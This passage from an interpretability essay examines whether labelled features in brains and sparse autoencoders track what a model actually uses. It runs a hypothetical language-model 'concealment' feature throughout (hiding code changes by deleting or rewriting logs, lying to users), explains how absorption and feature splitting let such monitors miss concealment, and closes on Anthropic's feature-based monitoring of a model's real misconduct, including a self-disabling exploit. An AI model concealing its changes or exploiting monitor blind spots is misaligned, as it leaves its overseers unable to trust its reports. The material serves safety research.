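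| Test unrelated tasks | The intervention harms attention, fluency or some other general ability |
| Go through the procedure without the current or the drug | The procedure itself, or what the participant expects, causes the effect |

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses random neurons as a comparison. It examines 2,672 neurons that the small language model Pythia-160M has in common with another model, GPT-2. These make up about 7% of the neurons of their type. Silencing them made the model's predictions much worse. Silencing equal numbers of other neurons, drawn at random from the same layers five times, did less harm.

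A random direction is a weak control. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles (cosine similarity is typically about 0.03), so a random direction usually has little in common with anything that later layers use. A concealment direction should also have effects that the direction for a likely correlate, such as file deletion, lacks.

### Why an effect does not settle the label

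Even with good comparisons, a feature can affect behaviour without tracking what its label says, just as the colour signal affected the choice of apples without tracking ripeness. Suppose the "concealment" feature really tracks file deletion, and the model relies on it when it plans to delete something. Silencing the feature will stop the model from hiding a change by deleting a log, and silencing random directions will not. Researchers who test only that task will wrongly conclude that they have confirmed the label.

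Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, then working out what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged. In this example, the two readings imply the same effect on one task and different effects on two others.

| Task | If the model uses the signal as concealment | If the model uses it as deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a change by deleting a log | Impaired | Impaired |
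| Hide a change by rewriting a log | Impaired | Unaffected |
| Openly delete temporary files | Unaffected | Impaired |

Many experiments on brains and networks include a task that should be unaffected. Few include tasks that separate the category from its correlates.

### Damage and stimulation in human brains

Brain damage can leave a person unable to recognise faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. In *Electrical stimulation of the left and right human fusiform gyrus*, Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues point out that such damage often extends beyond the fusiform gyrus, which makes it hard to tell what the FFA contributes to face recognition.

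In 1997, Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann described a person with the reverse pattern, who had trouble recognising objects and reading but recognised faces normally. This case makes it unlikely that faces are simply harder to recognise than objects and so are affected first by mild damage to a general system. If damage can impair either ability and spare the other, the brain must process faces and objects at least partly separately.

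Electrical stimulation is more precise. In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) studied a patient with electrodes in the right inferior temporal lobe. They used fMRI and electrode recordings to locate face-selective sites in the fusiform gyrus. Stimulating those sites distorted the patient's perception of faces. The review *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* describes a few patients who suddenly could not recognise whose face they were seeing when current reached face-selective regions on the right.

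Selectivity does not guarantee such an effect. Rangarajan and colleagues found face-selective sites on both sides of the brain in ten patients, but only stimulation on the right changed how the patients saw faces. Stimulating strongly face-selective sites on the left produced other visual effects, such as flashes of light. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports on 52 fusiform sites, 24 of them face-selective. Faces looked distorted during stimulation of only some of the face-selective sites, and never during sham stimulation with no current.

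Patients gave these last reports informally, at the bedside, while looking at a human face. Stimulating a site that responded to some visual feature of faces could have produced the same reports. The effects of stimulation also spread. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes one patient in whom stimulating any of four face-selective regions reduced face selectivity in distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere. A patient's report may therefore reflect a change in the whole network.

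### Stimulating and silencing face patches in monkeys

Experiments on monkeys allow tighter control. In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization* (2006), Afraz, Kiani and Esteky trained two macaques to judge whether a noisy picture, shown for 54 milliseconds, was a face. During the task, the researchers stimulated small clusters of cells at 31 face-selective sites (defined as those with a d′ above 1) and at 55 other sites.

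They measured the effect in terms of picture quality. Let *x* be the signal in the picture, from −100 for a clear non-face, through 0 for pure noise, to 100 for a clear face. Then

chance of answering "face" = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bx* + λ))

where *a* is the monkey's bias, *b* is its sensitivity to the picture and λ is the effect of stimulation. Suppose that *a* = 0, *b* = 0.05 and λ = 0.5. Stimulation then raises the chance of answering "face" to pure noise from 50% to 62%, which is what adding λ/*b* = 10 points of face signal to the picture would do.

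Stimulation shifted the monkeys' choices towards "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites. It did so at only one other site, which had narrowly missed the cut-off with a d′ of 0.94, and it never significantly shifted choices towards "non-face". More selective sites produced larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.64, when the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The correlation was not significant when the current came in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach these cells.

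However, the monkeys could answer only "face" or "non-face". Afraz and colleagues put bodies without visible faces among the non-faces, and masks and sculptures among the faces, so the monkeys could not simply have taken "face" to mean "animal". But a signal for roundness, or for dark spots where eyes usually are, might also have made "face" the better guess.

Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, instead silenced cells in ML, one of the two patches where Shi and colleagues later recorded the switch in the neural code. Two macaques searched a cluttered touchscreen display of 24 objects for a face, a monkey's body or a shoe. Before some sessions, the researchers silenced ML on one side of the brain by injecting the drug muscimol.

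Over 11 sessions, face detection fell by about 11%. The visibility at which the monkeys found half the faces rose from 0.37 to 0.45, where 1 is fully visible. Detection of bodies and shoes did not fall significantly, nor did face detection after injections just outside ML. Performance had recovered by the next test, a day or two later. The effect is modest, but on average the drug covered only about 44% of one of the brain's twelve face patches.

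These comparisons support the claim that monkeys use activity in ML to find faces. They also partly fill a gap in Shi and colleagues' evidence, which came from monkeys that did not have to do anything with the faces they saw. But about half the cells in ML are sensitive to simple contrasts, such as a bright forehead above darker eyes, and a monkey could find faces using these contrasts alone.

### When stimulation changes non-faces

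In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) tested whether perception of other objects also depends on face patches. Stimulating a patch strongly distorted macaques' perception of faces, provided the current reached the patch's centre. It did not affect their perception of many other objects, but it did affect their perception of apples, whose shape is consistent with a face, and cartoon houses, which look somewhat like faces.

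Both sides of the dispute over faces can explain the result with apples. On the feature-map view, the patch responds to round things and so contributes to seeing apples. On the domain-specific view, stimulation adds a face signal, which the rest of the brain can combine with an apple more easily than with, say, a ladder. In a Caltech press release, Doris Tsao, one of the researchers, described the brain's solution as a "hybrid" of specialised and general-purpose networks.

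They also found that stimulating the patch changed the perception of certain objects that did not activate it at all. The patch's activity can hardly be what normally makes those objects look as they do. Stimulation therefore shows what added activity can do, which may be more than the patch's own activity ever does.

Researchers cannot always predict the effect of stimulating a brain patch from the category it responds to most strongly. *It is not just the category* describes stimulating a patch in macaques that responds most strongly to bodies. The researchers expected this to make the animals choose "body" more often. Stimulation affected how the macaques categorised both bodies and inanimate objects, and the effect depended partly on where on the screen they had to look to answer.

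### Silencing units in image networks

In an artificial network, researchers can silence exactly the units they choose and test the network on every category it classifies. Early results gave little support for inferring a unit's importance from its selectivity. Morcos and colleagues (2018) silenced units and single directions and found that highly selective units were not especially important, according to *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026). *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which silencing a well-known unit that tracked the sentiment of a text made almost no difference to performance.

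One explanation is that overall accuracy hides losses in particular categories. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that a follow-up to Morcos and colleagues' work found that silencing selective units impaired recognition of some categories, but improvements in others often offset the losses. The impaired category was not always the one the unit preferred, so the unit's label did not always predict which category would be impaired.

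Leavitt and Morcos then asked whether networks need selective units at all. They trained networks to minimise

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

where selectivity is a version of the selectivity index. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a network that sorts pictures into ten categories, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 at a cost of about 2%. In another network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network less accurate. The penalty did not simply move selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units, because the highest selectivity they could find in any such direction fell too.

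The experiment shows that a network can learn to work without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

Hayne and colleagues found that selectivity and average activity together predict a unit's importance better than selectivity alone. For each category, they sorted the units in each layer of AlexNet into 16 equal groups, according to how selective they were for the category and how active they were on average. Silencing units did the most harm when they were both selective and very active. In one layer, it moved the correct answer for pictures of bookcases nearly 300 places down the network's ranking. This helps explain some earlier failures, because a unit with a high selectivity index can be inactive on most images and may then contribute little.

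They also trained a probe on each group. Some of the most accurate probes used units that responded much more strongly to everything else than to the category in question. Silencing those units did not affect the network's ability to recognise the category, so the network did not seem to rely on the information the probes could read from them.

### Silencing units as a group

Some interpretable units do affect a network's behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite Bau and colleagues (2020), who found units with recognisable meanings and changed what a network did by manipulating them. Clearer evidence comes from silencing all the units that share a preference. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) ran a four-step experiment on a version of AlexNet trained on photographs without category labels.

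1. Show the network the pictures that brain-imaging researchers use to find face, body, scene and word areas, and find the units that respond most to each.
2. Train a simple readout to recognise 1,000 categories from the network's activations.
3. Silence all the face units, or all the units of one of the other groups, and measure the change in accuracy for each category.
4. Use one set of images to find the ten most impaired categories and another set to measure their impairment, so that chance does not exaggerate it.

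When Prince and colleagues silenced the face units, the ten categories that depended most on those units lost an average of 53.2 percentage points of accuracy. When they silenced the scene units, accuracy on the same ten categories rose by 2.4 points. Silencing random units, in equal numbers from each layer, produced no meaningful pattern of specific losses.

The more strongly a category activated a group of units, the more silencing that group tended to reduce accuracy on the category (an average correlation of −0.57). This conflicts less with Morcos and colleagues' result than it seems to, because silencing one unit at a time can miss a contribution that many similar units share, and overall accuracy can hide a loss that affects only a few categories.

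Silencing the face units impaired recognition most for several dog breeds and for categories whose pictures often include people, such as seat belts and cradles. "Face" is a reasonable description of what these pictures have in common. But the network also used the signal as evidence for other things, such as dogs and seat belts, and the experiment did not test round objects or fur separately.

More recent models allow stimulation as well as silencing. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model whose units lie on a sheet, a little like cortex. Stimulating its face-selective units biased the model towards faces whatever the image, and suppressing the top 10% of them impaired face recognition. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a procedure from brain imaging to find language units in language models, then tested whether language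 tasks depend on them.

Researchers who use networks to predict the effects of brain damage must also choose how to match units to a brain region. The two equally accurate models of the FFA described earlier predicted very different deficits. Prince and colleagues suspect that the model restricted to positive weights is closer to how the brain uses the information, because many networks pass only positive activations from one layer to the next. To decide between the two models, researchers would need to compare both sets of predictions with the effects of real interventions on the brain.

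### How compensation can hide use

Suppose two units each contribute 1 to a total, and a later unit fires if the total is at least 1. The later unit still fires when either one is silenced alone, so a researcher who silences them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though silencing both stops the later unit from firing.

Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in mice in which this happened. A region in each half of the brain keeps a planned movement ready for a short time. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side could restore the other, which the researchers could not have learned from the first test alone.

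Language models can also compensate, without any learning. When researchers ablate an attention head, a component that carries information between words, later components sometimes change their output and partly replace what was lost. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the score of the correct next word, and later components add an extra 1.5 when the head is ablated. The measured effect is then only 0.5. Hu and colleagues note that this self-repair varies in size from input to input, so a small average effect can hide large effects on some inputs.

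Compensation can also develop over time. The effect of silencing ML shrank by about one percentage point with each session, perhaps because the monkeys learned to rely on the other side of the brain or on simpler visual features. *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025) describes a much larger recovery in a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Silencing the 20% of filters in one layer that mattered most for faces reduced accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%. Retraining the network with those filters permanently off restored accuracy to its original level.

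The network relied on those filters originally but no longer needed them after retraining. A claim that a system uses a signal must therefore specify the system and the time. Miao and Dobs did not identify which units took over, so the recovered network may have formed new face units or spread the work among more of them.

An immediate effect can mislead in the opposite direction. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate effect to disruption of other circuits that receive signals from the region. Suddenly losing that input can disrupt those circuits even if they can do the task without it.

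### Do readable SAE features steer well?

If the model always used features with good labels, the SAEs with the best labels should also be the best for steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 90 SAEs trained on three language models, giving each an average label score, using the detection method described earlier, and an average steering score.

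To score steering, they amplified a feature while the model followed an instruction. A second language model then rated the result from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it expressed the concept in the label (*C*), whether it followed the instruction (*I*) and whether it was fluent (*F*). The steering score is

3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so steering gets no credit for producing the right concept in unreadable text.

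Better labels were weakly correlated with better steering (rank correlation 0.30). In about 65% of random pairs of SAEs, ignoring ties, the one with better labels also steered better. Wang and colleagues then chose the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about its next word. Average steering scores rose from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40, still far below the maximum of 2. The correlation with label scores fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

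These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show how well a label score predicts an individual feature's usefulness for steering. The relationship also varied, with a correlation of 0.54 among the SAEs that used the fewest features at once. Still, a label score is a poor substitute for an intervention.

A feature that detects a concept well may be poor at steering the model, because detecting a concept in the input and producing it in the output are different jobs. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that different SAE features do these two jobs. A feature that fires when a model reads about concealment may have little influence on whether the model conceals anything, and a feature that makes the model conceal things when amplified may be poor at detecting concealment. Researchers therefore can't infer how well a feature steers from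 how well it detects, or vice versa.

### What else steering moves

Mueller and colleagues tested whether steering one concept also changes others. They generated sentences that varied in voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and topic (news, science, fantasy or other). Because they generated the sentences, they knew the correct labels for each one. They trained SAEs on two language models' activations for these sentences, and most SAE features responded to at most one concept.

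They then steered with the feature that had the most influence on each concept and used probes on the model's last layer to see what changed. Their measure of selectivity is

selectivity = change in the target / total change in the values of other concepts

Each change is the size of the shift in a log probability. With eight other values, such as "past tense" and "science", a score of 0.3 means that those values change on average about 40% as much as the target. Most of the SAEs had average scores between 0.25 and 0.33, although the best features scored much higher. Most of the features that had looked specific when the model was reading were not specific when researchers steered with them.

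The side effects were at least predictable. Each feature affected several concepts, but steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features barely interfered with each other. The measurements come from probes, which don't directly show how much the model's writing would change.

### How often ablating a feature matters

Single-token features, which fire on only one word or piece of a word, are a good test of ablation because researchers can check their labels exactly. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines 3.9 million features across six models, including many single-token features. Setting a single-token feature to zero significantly lowered the model's score for that word or piece in 178 of 208 conditions (about 86%).

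Most of these effects did not last. In 96% to 98% of cases, the word's rank among the model's predictions recovered to within twice its original value, so a word originally ranked tenth would end up no lower than twentieth. Features from two families of SAE had consistent effects, but those from a third were locally redundant, meaning that the model did not need them. According to the abstract, the likely reason is how each family was trained. So if ablating a concealment feature changes nothing, the model may not use information about concealment, or the SAE may have split that information among several features.

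### Steering beyond the normal range

Strong steering can produce effects that never occur when the model runs normally. Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times the highest activation it had reached on their training sentences. Suppose a feature's activation *a* never exceeds 10 on real text, and a later unit computes max(0, 0.1*a* − 2). On real text, 0.1*a* − 2 is at most −1, so the unit stays off. Steering the feature to five times its maximum sets *a* to 50, which raises the unit's activation to 3.

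Electrical stimulation has the same weakness. Afraz and colleagues note that even weak pulses excite many neurons at once, in a pattern that a real picture would rarely, if ever, produce. This may partly explain why Moeller and colleagues, by stimulating a face patch, could change the appearance of objects that normally don't activate it.

Researchers can reduce the problem by steering at several strengths, including some that the feature reaches on real inputs, and checking where the effect begins. They can also copy the feature's value from a closely matched input, such as the same coding task with nothing to hide. Ablating an SAE feature sets it to zero, which is within its normal range because most SAE features are at zero most of the time. The model's overall state may still be abnormal, because the feature may always be active when the rest of the state is as it is.

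Suppose a concealment feature reaches an activation of 10 in real transcripts, and the model starts hiding its changes only when researchers raise the feature to 50. The researchers have found a way to make the model hide things, but they have little evidence that the feature's ordinary activity contributes to concealment. If the model no longer hides changes by any method when they lower the feature from 10 to 0, but still deletes temporary files openly, they have much better evidence for a use claim.

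## Checking whether a single unit or direction is the right thing to label

Measuring a feature's selectivity, searching for counterexamples and ablating it all assume that the feature is a sensible thing to label. But a network can carry information about concealment without having a single unit, or even a single direction, that the label accurately describes. A second SAE trained on the same network may also divide the same information differently.

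### Information that no single unit carries

Suppose two units both respond to the length of a piece of code. Unit 1 responds slightly more if the code hides a change, and unit 2 responds slightly more if it doesn't.

| Code | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hides a change | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium, hides a change | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Long, hides a change | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Short, hides nothing | 1 | 2 | −1 |
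| Medium, hides nothing | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Long, hides nothing | 9 | 10 | −1 |

The best threshold on either unit alone sorts only four of the six pieces of code correctly, while the difference between the units, the direction (0.71, −0.71), sorts all six. That direction is therefore the right thing to label here. Someone labelling each unit separately would reasonably call both "long code" and miss the concealment.

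Sometimes no single direction is the right thing to label either. Suppose a monkey has to remember object A or object B for a recognition test or a recall test, and two units respond as follows.

| Situation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, object A | 10 | 10 |
| Recognition, object B | 0 | 0 |
| Recall, object A | 0 | 10 |
| Recall, object B | 10 | 0 |

Each of the two units averages 5 in both tests, so neither is selective for the kind of test. Any weighted sum of the units also has the same average in both tests, so no threshold along any direction can separate the tests. But the units' values always match in recognition and always differ in recall, so comparing them identifies the test perfectly.

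Neuroscientists say that a cell has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables, as *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* explains. The mixture is linear if the variables' effects add up, and nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on another, as in unit 1, which prefers A in one test and B in the other.

Hu and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment that found many nonlinear cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and memory. Two monkeys saw two objects in turn and had to remember them and their order for a recognition or recall test. The researchers recorded 237 cells and added noise to each cell's responses until its average was the same in both tests. A decoder using the cells together could still identify the test, and it was more accurate later in the trial and with more cells. The same method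 worked for each of the two objects. The researchers kept every cell and removed only its average preference, although Hu and colleagues describe this as excluding the selective neurons.

There were 24 combinations of test and objects. With enough cells like those recorded, a linear classifier could split these into two groups in all of the roughly 17 million possible ways. Simulated cells that each responded to only one variable allowed far fewer splits. When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test, the number of possible splits fell, although the decoder could still identify both objects. This suggests the monkeys rely on the mixed responses, but it is only a correlation. Mixed selectivity may also be less common than this experiment implies. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity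 in both areas.

If a linear classifier can pick out any group of situations, it can also pick out groups that nobody would think to name. Finding a direction for concealment would then be weak evidence that the network treats concealment as a category.

### Directions in face-patch recordings

A combination of cells can also be easier to name than any of the cells in it. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) reanalysed two sets of recordings from macaques. The first, from Vinken and colleagues, covered 449 sites in inferotemporal cortex while the monkeys looked at 1,379 pictures of faces and objects. The second covered 159 cells in the face patch AM and used 2,100 pictures of faces.

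Klindt and colleagues grouped the pictures by the pattern of activity they produced across all the cells, and took the centre of each group as a direction. For each cell and each direction, they gave a program the nine pictures that activated it most strongly and two new pictures, one of which also activated it strongly. The program picked the new picture that was more similar to one of the nine, using a similarity measure taken from an image-recognition network. In both sets of recordings, it picked correctly more often for directions than for single cells. The directions in the first set included some for faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters.

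Even adding two cells' activations sometimes helped. For most pairs, the pictures with the highest sum had little in common, but for some pairs they were more alike than the pictures that most activated either cell alone.

These directions are easier to interpret than single cells, but that doesn't show that the brain uses them. The method starts from groups of pictures that produce similar activity, which gives directions an advantage over single cells. Klindt and colleagues also found that directions were easier to interpret than units in untrained image networks, so the advantage doesn't depend on learning. Their analysis of human fMRI recordings provides better evidence, because directions matched across people and scanning sessions better than single voxels did.

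A direction may also be the right thing to label for only a short time. Shi and colleagues found that the face axis reversed in many of the cells they recorded.

### The assumption behind SAE labels

Researchers who label SAE features usually assume that a language model stores concepts as directions. A model has more concepts than units, so they also assume that the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

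Good evidence supports the weak form of this assumption, which is that models represent many concepts as directions. The strong form, called the strong feature hypothesis, is that everything a model represents is a direction with a simple meaning of its own, so a long enough list of labelled features would describe the whole computation. In 2024, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who works on SAEs argued that the strong form is probably wrong.

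A part of a model can have a clear job without having a meaning that anyone could find by reading the passages that activate it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A part's job can also depend on what it is connected to. In small language models, some features help track whether a noun is singular or plural, but their most strongly activating passages suggest something more specific.

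The argument that matters most for safety is that a system can do something systematically without representing it anywhere. A chess program may choose one move over another because it has searched hundreds of moves ahead, and no part of it has to contain the reason for that choice. Similarly, a language model might conceal things through many separate habits, without having a direction for concealment.

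These arguments establish only what is possible, and a language model may not contain anything like a chess program's search. But they do show that the weak form is enough for using one feature to detect one kind of concealment, while concluding that a model is concealing nothing because you found no active concealment feature requires something close to the strong form.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

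If an SAE found the model's own list of concepts, a larger SAE should find the same features and perhaps some rarer ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using SAEs of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction of the model's activations improved. A feature that improved reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there.

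Researchers found that larger SAEs had some features that smaller ones lacked, and others that were narrower versions of features in the smaller ones. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure", so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Dividing a feature into narrower versions is called feature splitting. In an earlier example, a feature for text in the base64 encoding split into three, including one for letters and one for digits.

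Features can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along six separate directions. A small SAE might learn those six. A larger one might learn nine features instead, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both describe a blue square perfectly, but the penalty that keeps SAEs sparse favours the second. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, then

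with six features: **h** = 1 × **blue** + 1 × **square**, and the amounts add up to 2

with nine features: **h** = 1.41 × **blue square**, and the amounts add up to 1.41

The model hasn't changed, and it may never represent blue squares as a category. The SAE learns the combination because it can then describe a blue square with one active latent instead of two.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations like this in a real SAE with 49,152 features by training a second SAE on its feature directions. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features may have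 contained something the parts didn't capture. Still, a "concealment" feature could easily be a combination such as "concealment in code", or one of several fragments of a broader feature.

### Training runs that disagree

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features when they are trained with different seeds, which set the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose report that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features.

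In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each feature reappeared. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5%.

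Removing the unstable features changed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. But they fired on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. A feature for a rare kind of misconduct would also fire rarely, so a small average effect on predicting ordinary text provides little reassurance about it.

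Although the unstable features differed from run to run, as a group they occupied much the same region of the space. A made-up example with three directions shows how this can happen. One run learns

**x** = (1, 0, 0), **y** = (0, 1, 0), **z** = (0, 0, 1)

and another learns

**p** = (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), **q** = (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), **r** = (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so none reappears under the 0.7 rule. But both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace, which is the set of all states that can be written as weighted sums of the directions. For example, the state (3, 3, 0) is exactly 3**x** + 3**y** in the first run and exactly 4**p** + **q** + **r** in the second.

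Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect in artificial data. They crowded 20 of 100 true directions into a plane and trained SAEs on the data. Features for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the crowded 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. Crowding can therefore make features unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

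Stability across training runs is a useful check on a label because it can catch a failure that label scores miss. Most of the stable features disappeared when SAEs were trained on a randomised copy of GPT-2. But a stable feature is not necessarily one of the model's own categories. For example, if a single feature for "blue square" gives a lower training loss than separate features for "blue" and "square", every run may learn the combined feature.

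### How absorption makes silence misleading

For the same reason, a general feature can fail to fire on some of the cases it seems to cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features that seemed to detect a word's first letter in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One feature fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". The model could still spell "short", and a probe could still identify its first letter from the activations.

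They traced the information to a different feature, one that fired on forms of the word "short". Its direction contained a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But on this word it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature usually did, so it contributed about as much of that component. Ablating the feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed that component from the feature, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

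Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It happens when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE can represent "short" by activating both features, or it can build the general feature into the narrow one and activate only that. Training favors the second option because it activates fewer features. They confirmed this with artificial data in which a general feature was present in 25% of cases and a narrower one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned not to activate the general feature when the narrower one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases where the general feature should have fired.

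Suppose the same thing happens to concealment. The SAE has a general concealment feature and a narrower one for deleting logs to hide a change. Concealment and log deletion each have a strength of 10.

| What the model does | General "concealment" feature | Narrow "log deletion" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a change by rewriting a log | 10 | 0 |
| Lies to the user about a change | 10 | 0 |
| Hides a change by deleting a log | 0 | 14.1 |
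| Hides nothing | 0 | 0 |

Someone watching only the general feature can't tell the last two rows apart. If only 5 of 100 test cases of concealment involve deleting logs, the feature will have a hit rate of 95%. If the model later comes to delete logs in 60 of every 100 cases, the hit rate will fall to 40%, and every miss will be a case of log deletion. Ablating the general feature in those cases will change nothing, even if the model is using information about concealment.

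Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those that used fewer features at once. But nearly all the evidence comes from spelling. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák tried two measures of absorption on whether a word begins with a capital letter. Using the measure based on directions, he found absorption in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for random directions. Using the measure based on ablation, he found none among 727 words in one model or 273 in another. We therefore don't yet know how often absorption affects an abstract concept such as concealment.

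### Useful without being unique

SAEs can still be useful despite these problems. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

This is a good defence of many uses. If a feature detects concealment reliably on fresh and varied cases, someone can use it to choose transcripts for review, whether or not another SAE would have found it. The defence doesn't justify claiming that the feature is *the* model's representation of concealment, or treating its inactivity as evidence that the model represents no concealment. Both depend on how the SAE divided up the space.

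### Four checks

A labeller can test how much a label depends on that division.

1. **Train the SAE again with other seeds.** Look for a direction close to the labelled one in each new run, and check whether it fires on the same inputs. A few runs can reveal an unstable feature, but they can't show that a feature is very stable. If it reappears in five runs out of five, one can be 95% confident only that it would reappear in more than about 55% of runs. If it doesn't reappear, compare the subspaces that it and its neighbours span, because the label may belong to the group.
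2. **Change the size of the dictionary.** A smaller SAE may show that "concealment" is part of something broader, such as "secrets". A larger one may split it into several kinds, and the labeller can then check whether the general feature still fires on each of them.
3. **Compare the feature with a probe.** Train the probe on cases of concealment that people have identified, and read the cases that it catches and the feature misses. If the same narrow feature is active in most of them, absorption is a likely explanation. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no SAE's features matched the probes at identifying first letters. A probe can rely on correlates too, so people need to check which of the two is right. A linear probe would also miss information arranged like the recognition and recall example, which calls for a nonlinear one.
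4. **Remove the feature and look for the information again.** Subtract the feature's contribution from the activations and train a new probe on what is left, much as Haxby and colleagues tested voxels after excluding those that responded most.

Suppose a probe identifies concealment 95% of the time before the labelled direction is subtracted and 93% afterwards. Other features must then carry nearly all of the same information, so the model could still have it even if the labelled feature is inactive or ablating it has no effect. To find out whether the model uses that information, the labeller would have to ablate those other features as well. If accuracy instead falls to chance, the labelled direction carried all the information the probe could detect.

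Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers who find a selective unit check whether the wider population carries the same information, and that those who find a pattern across a population check whether a few units are enough to explain the behaviour. If ablating three units out of thousands removes the behaviour as completely as ablating the whole pattern, it is better to label those three units.

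## When a labelled feature supports a safety claim

Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the opening case, is a good model to try these tests on because Anthropic examined its labelled features during real misconduct and compared them with other evidence. Anthropic describes several episodes, including the exploit that disabled itself.

### Which features were active

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. To choose features, Anthropic started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by unintended means). An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts for these concepts, and Anthropic used the pairs to find matching features. It later added features that had stood out in particular transcripts.

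During training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. The pipeline flagged a transcript if that activation would have been in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, an earlier version of the model trained to describe an activation vector in words. The verbaliser writes a new description each time, whereas an SAE feature keeps one label. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can contain made-up details, but treats a concept that keeps appearing in them as solid evidence.

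| What the model did | Labels of active features | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
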